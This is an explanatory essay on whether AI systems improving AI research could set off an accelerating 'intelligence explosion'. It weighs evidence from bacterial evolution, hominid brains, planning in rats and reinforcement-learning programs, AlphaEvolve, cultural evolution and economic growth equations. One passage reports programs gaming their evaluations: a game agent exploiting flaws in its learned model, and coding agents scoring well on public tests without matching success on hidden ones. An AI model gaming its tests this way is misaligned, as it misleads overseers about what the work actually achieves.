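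The team then thawed that population's ancestors to see how the ability had developed. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, a tiny fraction of the bacteria could grow on citrate at around generation 31,000, but only very slowly. Their descendants took a couple of thousand more generations to become good enough at it to take over the flask. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years the ability had appeared in only one of the twelve populations. 31,500 human generations would take nearly 800,000 years.

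The ability may have taken so long to evolve because it required one very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or because other mutations had to come first. Blount's team tested this by rerunning evolution from the frozen samples. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability again, so some preparatory change had happened by about generation 20,000.

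Biologists call this kind of dependence on the past historical contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that it arises when a mutation helps only if certain earlier mutations are already present. This limits what selection can gain from its huge number of parallel trials. If mutation B helps only bacteria that already have mutation A, A usually has to become common before B has much chance to spread, however many bacteria there are. Leon and colleagues add competition as a cause of delay. A weak ability to eat citrate had little chance against other mutations while those still offered large benefits, so the population had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until that competition eased.

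Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the emphasis on the trait's rarity in 2016. They grew *E. coli* in media with plenty of citrate and little or no other food, so that even slight growth on citrate gave an immediate advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating strains. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and further improvements followed within 100 generations. They concluded that the trait had been rare in Lenski's flasks because of the conditions there.

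Their result means that 31,500 generations is a poor measure of how hard the problem is for mutation and selection. Lenski's bacteria got new glucose every day, and using it faster was usually the surest way to leave more descendants. When experimenters made citrate use matter most, mutation and selection produced a first solution in less than 1/2,000 as many generations. The speedup came from people choosing the goal and rewarding the first small step towards it. The mutations were still undirected, and nobody had tested them beforehand by thought or computer simulation.

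Part of the advantage that Vinge credits to thought experiments may therefore come from knowing what to look for. His comparison still holds in a weaker form, because choosing a goal in advance also takes foresight, and wild species seldom live in an environment that someone has designed to favor one ability. But the size of the advantage clearly depends on how the problem is set up. Both experiments also started from a bacterium that already had a gene it uses to take in citrate when there is no oxygen. Mutation mostly had to get that gene working in air, so neither experiment shows how long selection would need to build such a gene from nothing.

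### Whether selection ever sped itself up

Natural selection can favour changes that make natural selection work better, and sex is the clearest example. *Selfish Genes, Pleiotropy and the Origin of Recombination* (Hey 1998) describes how selection on one gene interferes with selection on others close to it on the chromosome. A good gene may be stuck beside a bad one. A mutation that causes more shuffling can separate them, which improves the mutation's own chance of spreading. Hey credits this finding to the biologists Sarah Otto and Nick Barton. It is a small natural counterpart of Good's loop, in which a process improves its own method.

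If MacKay's model is even roughly right, the improvement was large. Yet it did not set off runaway evolution, partly because a more efficient search has immediate disadvantages. Otto and Lenormand (2002) review the disadvantages of sex, which include sexually transmitted diseases and a "twofold" cost of reproducing in pairs. A couple has to raise twice as many surviving offspring as a single asexual parent to keep up.

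Biologists still disagree about what makes up for this disadvantage. One proposal is that sex clears out harmful mutations, but this explanation requires more than one new harmful mutation per individual per generation. Keightley and Eyre-Walker (2000), in *Deleterious Mutations and the Evolution of Sex*, estimated that species with short generations have far fewer than that. Sex may persist for reasons that have little to do with how fast it lets a species adapt.

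Evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variation, is limited in the same way, because selection cannot favor faster evolution for the sake of later generations. In several of Lenski's populations, faults in DNA repair raised the mutation rate many times over. The faults spread because they were in the same cells as beneficial mutations they had helped to cause. But most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm matters more once the easy improvements are gone. At least one of these populations later evolved a lower mutation rate.

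Sex was also a one-time gain, because a species that already shuffles its genes thoroughly benefits little from shuffling them more. It did not shorten the trials either. Watkins points out that sexual species tend to have smaller populations and longer generations than asexual ones. In Solomonoff's toy model the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, but after sex evolved they stayed the same length or grew longer.

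This history is weak evidence against a runaway in AI research, because researchers can look for changes that speed up their own work, even if those changes set them back at first. The time each trial takes is a closer parallel, since automated researchers would also have to wait for their experiments.

### The argument from hominid brains

Yudkowsky takes the biological evidence to favor faster self-improvement. He observes that natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no new mechanism as important as sexual reproduction, so its ability to improve designs stayed roughly constant. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each further gain should have taken far longer than the one before. He sees no sign of that in the fossils. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that walked upright,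 and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

He then asks what would happen if the mind being improved did the improving. Suppose intelligence rises in proportion to the total effort spent improving it. It rises in a straight line under steady outside pressure. If intelligence itself supplies the effort, growth becomes exponential, as in Bostrom's model when the difficulty stays the same. If returns are better than proportional, growth is faster than exponential. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck, because it is too weak to match what evolution achieved over long periods, or to break through and improve very quickly. But exponential growth can also be slow, and the fossils do not show how fast it would be.

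The timeline alone is not enough to support the claim about returns, because a skull shows how large a brain was but not how well it worked. Yudkowsky argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with a little less, and extra thinking brought hardly any benefit, natural selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains in the human line kept growing, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Extra thinking must therefore have been worth the energy for much of that time. A fourfold increase is also small, which counts against the view that every further step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

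This argument is persuasive for most of the period but weaker for the end of it. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns to bigger or better brains may have levelled off recently. Brains could have stopped growing because babies with large heads are hard to deliver, though he is not sure that heads are at that limit. A human-level AI system would start from this last part of the curve, where there is the least evidence.

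Another difficulty is that selection pressure for intelligence may not have been constant. As early humans came to rely more on intelligence, competition among them would have depended more on it and less on strong teeth or resistance to disease. If selection for intelligence became ten times stronger, each later improvement could have required ten times as much selection without any delay appearing in the fossil record.

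Yudkowsky replies with the formulas for how mutations spread. If the 3% advantage in his example fell to 0.3%, the mutation would take about 8,750 generations to spread, and the chance that it spread at all would drop from 6% to 0.6%. If the benefits of better brains had become that small, evolution would nearly have stopped.

The reply shows that each mutation must have kept bringing more offspring, but not that each added as much intelligence as the last. Where people compete for mates or status, someone slightly cleverer than the rest can win most of the reward, so each step could be a smaller gain in ability than the one before and still spread just as fast. Yudkowsky grants this for sexual selection and lowers his estimate, but still thinks that finding diminishing returns in the record takes a strained reading. That reading is not strained if brains grew mainly because of rivalry with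 other humans, as in many accounts of human evolution. Shared culture is a further complication, because it may explain much of what people achieve and chimpanzees do not.

Applying the argument to AI also requires assuming that engineers face similar difficulties to evolution. Yudkowsky claims only that engineers should find each stage easier than blind selection did, because they can plan, reason backwards from a goal and use general ideas. But they might find the early stages vastly easier and the last ones only slightly easier, in which case their progress would slow as they approached human level. He thinks this unlikely because people and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so whoever could build the shared part should not have much trouble with the rest. However, today's AI systems write good code without having first acquired a chimpanzee's skills, so the order in which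 abilities evolved is a doubtful guide to which improvements engineers will find hard.

The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom raised against Chalmers's evolutionary argument applies here too, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how difficult it was. Yudkowsky takes up their analysis, which builds on earlier work by Hanson. Suppose many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average. A few burglars open all five by luck. They will have spent about as long on a lock that usually takes ten hours as on one that usually takes a hundred. Similarly, if the evolution of intelligence required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of the planets where it succeeded, and the gaps between them would not indicate how unlikely each step was.

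On Earth such gaps would be hundreds of millions of years long. The origin of life or of complex cells could have been such a step. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are so short that they are unlikely to have included one, and the same is probably true of the 50 million years or so from mouse-like ancestors to humans. So this selection effect may hide enormous difficulty early in the history of life, but it has little effect on the part of the record the argument relies on.

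Choosing the human lineage introduces a different bias, which the reply about hard steps does not remove. The argument relies on the mammal lineage in which intelligence was most advantageous. Chimpanzees had the same ancestors and just as long to evolve, but their brains stayed about a quarter of the size of ours. Yudkowsky sees the lead of a single species as a sign of good returns, since under diminishing returns other species should have nearly caught up. This lead could equally mean that the benefits of better brains outweighed their drawbacks only in unusual circumstances, in which case the human record would overstate what the same effort achieves elsewhere.

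## Experiments that compare thinking ahead with trial and error

Vinge contrasts slow natural selection with humans, who get much further by running what-ifs in their heads. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have tested parts of the claim about what-ifs by measuring how many real trials an animal or a program saves when it can practise in a model first. Most of the savings are far smaller than a factor of thousands, and they depend on how good the model is.

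### From Craik's model to Dennett's ladder

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the brain holds a small-scale model of the world and of the animal's own possible actions. The animal could try several actions on the model, choose the best, and prepare for a situation before it arises. The model need not look like what it represents, as long as it works in the same way. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but calculates the height of the tide in advance.

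The philosopher Karl Popper said that thinking ahead lets people's hypotheses die in their stead. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, expanded this idea into a hierarchy of four kinds of creature in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Darwinian creatures are born with a fixed design, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions during their lives and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures try actions in their heads first, so they can reject the worst ones before acting. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools that others have made, such as words, numbers and maps.

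Vinge moved almost directly from the Darwinian creature to the Popperian one, saying little about animals that learn by trial and error. Such an animal can test hundreds of actions in a lifetime. Its mistakes take time and cause injuries, but only a fatal mistake is as bad as a failed mutation. To find out what inner simulation adds, researchers have to compare it with trial-and-error learning as well as with natural selection.

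### Rats that look ahead

Edward Tolman, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even rats have a mental map of their surroundings. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group found nothing for ten days and kept making many wrong turns. On the eleventh day the experimenters began to feed this second group, and by the next day it made about as few wrong turns as the first. These rats had evidently learned the layout while wandering without food, and used it as soon as they had a reason to.

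With the map, these rats needed about ten fewer days of rewarded practice, but they made no fewer trips through the maze, since they had built the map from eleven real runs. A model saves real trials only when the animal can reuse it for something new. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could do this by training them to reach food along a roundabout path, then blocking that path and opening 18 others. More than a third of the rats picked the one that led almost straight to where the food had been. But a lamp near the food could have guided them, and other laboratories got mixed results when they repeated the experiment.

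Neuroscientists have since recorded brain activity that may show the rat using its map. The hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is at a particular spot. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that while a rat paused at a fork, the cells for places ahead of it fired in order, along one branch and then the other. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that shortly before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in a burst that traced the route it was about to take, even when it had not made that trip before. Such bursts cover a route roughly ten to twenty times as fast as the rat can run it.

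Neuroscientists disagree about whether rats use these bursts to decide. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that the bursts mostly retraced places the rats had visited earlier, and did not predict where they would go next. Even if rats do plan this way, they preview routes at twenty times running speed, which is far less than thousands of times.

### Twenty genes and a million combinations

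Trial and error within a lifetime can also speed up natural selection. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms that each have a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. There are 1,048,576 possible networks, and a network is useful only if all 20 connections are right. Because one with 19 right is as useless as one with none, natural selection alone can't favor networks that are nearly right.

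In Hinton and Nowlan's model, each gene fixes a connection as present, fixes it as absent, or leaves it open as a switch that the organism sets for itself. During its life, the organism tries random combinations of its open switches, and if it finds the winning network, it keeps it. Its offspring inherit the genes but not the settings. An organism that finds the network early has more offspring than one that finds it late or never.

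The simulation started with 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 guesses. On average, half of an organism's genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. An organism with a wrong gene can never succeed. The chance of having none is 0.75 to the power 20, or about 0.3%, so only about three organisms in the first generation could succeed. A typical one has 13 open switches, which allow 8,192 combinations, so it has about a one in nine chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses. Within a few generations, some organism is therefore likely to succeed and leave far more offspring than the rest. The offspring with more correct genes have fewer switches left to set, so they succeed sooner and the correct genes spread.

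The population found the network after producing far fewer than a million organisms with learning, but never found it without learning. Even if an organism without learning had been born with the winning genes, mating with ordinary organisms would have broken up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan note that a winner would have left fewer than one winning child on average without learning, and more than one with it. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning makes an otherwise useless partial set of genes valuable. Dustin Van Hofwegen and his colleagues helped their bacteria in a similar way by growing them on citrate, which rewarded the first slight ability to eat it.

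The result shows that learning reduces the number of organisms the search needs, but not that it reduces the number of guesses. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, about as many as there are possible networks. A guess takes far fewer resources than a new organism and, by Hinton and Nowlan's reckoning, can help the search almost as much. By that estimate, a lifetime of 1,000 guesses helps at most about as much as 1,000 births.

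The guesses were also real trials, because the organism rewires its actual network and sees whether it works, as a Skinnerian creature would. It must be able to recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and accepted that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think natural selection can usually proceed through small improvements.

### Programs that practise in a learned model

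Computer scientists can measure the value of inner simulation more exactly, because they can run the same program with and without it. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, such as points in a game. A program that learns a model of its world goes through a cycle:

1. It acts in the real environment and records each situation, its action, the reward and what happened next.
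2. It trains a neural network to predict the next situation and the reward from the present situation and the action. This network is the world model.
3. It starts from a recorded situation and has the model predict the results of a series of actions, without touching the real environment.
4. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to favour the actions with the best predicted results.
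5. It tries the new policy in the real environment. This leads it into new situations, and it uses the new records to correct the model.

Richard Sutton built an early version of this cycle, called Dyna, around 1990. His textbook with Andrew Barto includes a test in a small maze. A program that learned only from real moves needed about 25 trips from start to goal before it took close to the shortest route. Adding five imagined moves after each real one cut this to about five trips, but adding 50 only cut it to about three. Every program took about 1,700 moves on its first trip, because imagined moves don't help until the program has found the goal once.

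EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned Atari video games from two hours of play per game and averaged nearly twice the score of human testers. It came close to the results of DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015 that had needed about 39 days of play per game, or 500 times as much. But the two programs differed in many ways besides inner simulation. In 2023 a program called BBF did about as well as EfficientZero on the same two hours without planning or practising in imagined games. It used a larger network and went over its recorded experience many times. Inner simulation therefore accounts for only part of the factor of 500, perhaps a small part.

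DreamerV3 (2023) handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without learning from human examples. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps. An earlier version of Dreamer taught a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour of real time.

More recent programs need even less practice of their own. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained the world model of Dreamer 4 (2025) on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. The program then practised only inside the model, and still got diamonds when it played the real game, though in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65 to 80% of the time.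 It chose each movement by predicting the results of several and comparing them with a picture of the goal. This took about 16 seconds per movement, which is longer than the movement takes.

How much real trial and error these two programs saved depends on whether people's trials are counted too. Dreamer 4 made no trials of its own before the test, but the recordings came from thousands of hours of human play. In a field with no such recordings, a program would have to gather the experience itself.

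### What happens when the model is wrong

A program that practises in a model of a task may get better at handling the model without getting better at the task. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed this in 2018 with a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a program entirely inside its own learned version of the game, and it found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting. It scored 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random moves score about 210. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions noisier, so such tricks no longer worked reliably. The program's score fell to 918 in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

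This kind of failure is hard to avoid, because a program that picks the actions with the best predicted results tends to pick those whose results the model overestimates. The more actions it considers, the more such errors it encounters. Thinking faster doesn't help, and may make the problem worse unless the thinker also checks its conclusions more often.

Errors also build up over a long prediction. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils everything after it. A ten-step prediction is then right about 90% of the time, a 100-step prediction 37%, and a 500-step prediction less than 1%. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues got good results by keeping imagined sequences short and starting each one from a situation that had occurred. The program then needs a steady supply of real situations.

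Where engineers understand the physics well, they can write a simulator instead of having the program learn a model. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions, using thousands of processor cores to gather about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. In the simulator, the hand typically reached 50 targets in a row, the most the test allowed. The real hand typically reached 13. The engineers had varied friction, weights and other properties at random during training so that the program could not rely on any one version of the simulated physics. Without these variations, the real hand typically reached none.

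### Language models that propose and tests that select

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding better algorithms, combines foresight with trial and error. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs automatically. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and asks for an improvement. It runs and scores each new program, then adds the program to the collection used in the next round.

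This process resembles natural selection, except that a language model proposes the mutations. The model has learned from a great deal of code, so it can suggest changes that a programmer might think of. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contrasts these informed changes with random flips of characters. AlphaEvolve still tests every proposal, because the model cannot reliably predict which ones will work.

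Better proposals reduce the number of trials needed. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions of proposals from small language models, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. That is roughly a thousandfold reduction, close to Vinge's figure. But the two systems worked on different problems, and FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single proposal. AlphaEvolve may therefore not use less computing overall, even though it needs fewer proposals.

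AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on 49 in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, the system also freed 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres and cut the training time of Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. This is a small but real example of Good's loop, although a 1% saving does very little to speed up the next round.

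Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from a year later, lists larger gains. In two days the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. If "months" means three, AlphaEvolve was about 45 times faster. It also helped a neural network find workable settings for an electricity grid in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These figures come from the company, which had an incentive to pick its best examples.

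In November 2026 Google researchers applied a similar method to programs for quantum computers. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) explains that this time they could not test the proposals by running them, because neither ordinary computers nor today's small quantum processors can run such programs. Instead, teams of agents based on Gemini 4 had to prove that each proposal worked, and a program called Lean checked every step of the proof. Every four hours, agents from the different teams compared ideas.

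Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports gains of 2.49 to 290 times. For most tasks, the gain is the reduction in the estimated resources needed to run the program, calculated as the number of error-protected quantum bits multiplied by the number of times the program performs a certain resource-intensive operation. The resources needed for a nuclear fusion simulation fell by a factor of 11.8. The largest gain was for a routine that calculates a single mathematical function.

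In this case, thinking ahead completely replaced trials in the real world, because mathematics defines exactly what a quantum program does. The proofs cannot show how a real machine will perform, and Infobae notes that the full simulations would still need more than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to offer. The researchers also gave some credit to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and to how they had designed the teams.

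Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each with 100 rounds. The best program at the end was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, so most of the effort went into dead ends. About 30% of the lines of code that the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run, which looks more like trial and error that loses track of earlier attempts than like planning.

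Pelleriti and colleagues also took intermediate programs from the mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust the numbers in them, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the adjusted program did at least as well as the best program from the full run. Some runs also exploited their tests, as Ha and Schmidhuber's program exploited its model. In two of the four systems, higher scores on the public tests did not lead to higher scores on hidden tests for at least 30% of the programming problems. These were short runs with publicly available systems, so AlphaEvolve itself may waste less.

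*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that systems like AlphaEvolve can run short of good ideas when they are applied to wider areas of science, and that results improved when the system did research before writing code. But these systems work only where results can be tested automatically, so Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, which make up much of science outside mathematics and computing.

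### Copying and selecting without understanding

Vinge assumed that humans outdo other animals because they think ahead. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to copying. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people imitate those who do well, small improvements get passed on, and over many generations a group develops techniques that none of its members could have invented or could fully explain.

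One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but eating manioc prepared that way could slowly poison someone over years. A clever person who skipped steps to save work would not discover the mistake through foresight or a lifetime of trial and error. People who copied the whole procedure would stay healthy.

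Robin Hanson used a similar view of history against Eliezer Yudkowsky when they debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals when they became able to share innovations and build on them. He expected AI to advance in the same way, through many improvements spread across many companies, with no single system improving itself far beyond the rest. Yudkowsky replied that culture depends on a better brain, since chimpanzees can live among people without picking up human technology.

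In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether technology can improve without understanding. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their times to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, out of a possible 154 or so. But when asked to predict which of two wheels would be faster, the last students in the chains did no better than the first, with about 4.5 right answers out of ten.

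In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved no faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both how far the weights are from the centre and how they are balanced, the two things that matter. Students who inherited half of the explanation learned more about that half and less about the other, and they tried a narrower range of wheels, so a wrong model can hold back people as well as programs.

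But the students did not search blindly. With 12 positions on each of four spokes, there are 20,736 possible wheels, yet a chain came close to the best one after 25 tries. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin points out that they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Derex and his colleagues agreed that such intuitions sped up the improvement. And when François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021, understanding did rise along with the wheels' speed.

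So the experiment shows that people can make progress with a poor model, but not how much faster they would go with a good one. Henrich's account is most convincing for traditional technologies that took centuries to develop. It is less convincing for modern physics and engineering, where people often calculate a design before they build it.

AI progress could be fast even if culture explains human success, because copying is easier for AI systems than for people. A company can install what one system has learned in a million others almost at once. If sharing knowledge made humans powerful, it could also make automated researchers powerful, even if none of them thought much better than a person.

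### How far "thousands of times faster" holds

Vinge's figure is modest for a comparison with natural selection. Someone who spends ten minutes working out how to ford a river has used less than a millionth of a human generation. A person who tried three crossings instead might need an afternoon, so most of the gap is between natural selection and learning within a lifetime. Thinking ahead reduces the risk of drowning and accounts for the rest of the gap, perhaps a factor of ten or twenty in this example.

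Results from programs that learn their own models fall in a similar range. Learning a model reduced the practice they needed about eightfold in Sutton's maze and up to a few hundredfold in Atari games, though other improvements contributed to the Atari results. OpenAI's robot hand got practice thousands of times faster than real time, but only because people already knew the physics well enough to write it down, and even then much of the skill did not carry over to the real hand.

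For a forecast about AI, the comparison with human researchers matters more. They already think ahead and use computers for simulations too long to do in their heads. An automated researcher might write better simulators, but it would have to wait for them to run, as it would for any other experiment.

AI research has an advantage here because researchers are studying programs, which they can test without building anything physical. But they have no quick way to calculate what most new training methods will do. They try out ideas on small networks as models of large ones, and a method that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one. How much an automated researcher gains from thinking ahead will therefore depend on how well small, quick experiments predict the results of large, slow ones.

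## Mathematical models of research that improves the researcher

Ideas will still get harder to find, no matter how much faster or better an automated researcher thinks. Economists have combined this difficulty and the growing supply of research in one equation, which gives an exact condition for progress to speed up.

### The growth equation

The equation comes from a model of economic growth that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Then

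dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rise in A per unit of time, and ^ means "to the power of". (The full equation also has a constant for the productivity of each researcher. It changes the speed of growth but not the conditions below.)

The exponents λ and 1−β are elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If λ is 0.7, increasing the number of researchers by 1% produces about 0.7% more progress. Ord explains that economists usually set λ at one or less because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.

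β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is one, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the effort that once took efficiency from 1 to 2 now takes it from 100 to 101.

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises with a fixed team, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises in proportion to A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, *r* is one.

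Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. As A rises, the same chips can run more of these systems, so L equals C × A, where C is the amount of compute that runs them. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate is now C^λ × A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above one. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which passes one at the same point.) The substitution assumes that better methods make AI researchers cheaper to run as fast as they make them cheaper to train. It also gives the machines greater numbers but no greater intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

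Because *r* is a ratio of two growth rates, economists can estimate it from history without knowing λ and β separately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes this as the conventional test in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the test predicts an explosion. But limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay it. AI companies took years to hire their human researchers. If a company added a million automated researchers in a month, they might duplicate far more of each other's work, which would make λ lower than the historical record suggests.

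### Three regimes

Under the equation, progress can fade, stay steady or accelerate. The table shows an example of each, in which β equals one and efficiency takes six months to double for the first time.

| | Fading (*r* = 0.8) | Steady (*r* = 1) | Accelerating (*r* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | The same | 0.87 times |
| Time to a 16-fold gain | 30 months | 24 months | 20 months |
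| Time to a thousandfold gain | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 50 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| Infinite efficiency | Never | Never | At 3.9 years |

When *r* is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The sum 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + ... months approaches about 46 months, which gives the 3.9 years. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. Progress never stops, but the twentieth doubling takes almost seven years.

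The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. They reach a 16-fold gain within a few months of one another, and measurements of AI progress are rough enough that such a difference could go unnoticed. The accelerating case also speeds up slowly at first, because efficiency has to double five times before the pace doubles. Progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start only after nearly 17 doublings, which takes about three and a half years.

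With β at one, an *r* of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which is above the usual limit. A λ that high could describe machines that get better as well as more numerous. If λ is one and β is 0.83, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and the date of infinite efficiency is later, at 4.6 years. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ and β.

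### Why the infinity is not a prediction

Efficiency becomes infinite in the accelerating case because nothing in the equation limits it, but real methods have limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research, or by a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion. A ceiling at a factor of a million would keep efficiency finite in the accelerating example, but it would not prevent an explosion. Growth would end at 3.6 years, and by then progress would be 16 times as fast as at the start.

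Ord instead objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. AI improves in steps, because a new method helps with research only after someone has built it into a working system. He calls the time to complete one loop the generation time. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, however short, capability stays finite at every date, as in the earlier example with a fixed delay in each generation.

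Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite and the gains add up without limit. Beyond that, the size of each gain hardly matters. He compares two loops. The first multiplies A by 2^A each round, but its *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time, and A never reaches infinity. The second adds only 1/*n* to A in its *n*th round, but that round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time, and A does reach infinity.

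In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already distinguished growth rates that rise without limit from output that becomes infinite at a particular date. Ord adds that if each step takes some minimum time, output cannot become infinite in finite time, even if growth is faster than exponential. He thinks that in an explosion, progress might speed up while automation shortens the steps, then become exponential at a much faster rate than before once the steps cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

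This affects how the explosion ends more than whether it happens. If the steps shrank from a year to a month and each still brought the same percentage gain, a year's worth of progress would take a month. Ord warns that a tenfold speedup would bring many of the dangers even without further acceleration.

### Whether retraining blocks the loop

Training may be the longest step in the loop, since some new methods help only when a company trains a new model with them. If training always took about three months, as it does today, it would eventually account for most of the loop's time as the other steps got faster.

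Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, argues that companies can shorten training too. When training efficiency doubles, they can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's median estimate is that efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast, as in the accelerating example above. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but takes about 20% longer to do so. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most, because where one doubling would have been enough to double the pace, two are now needed.

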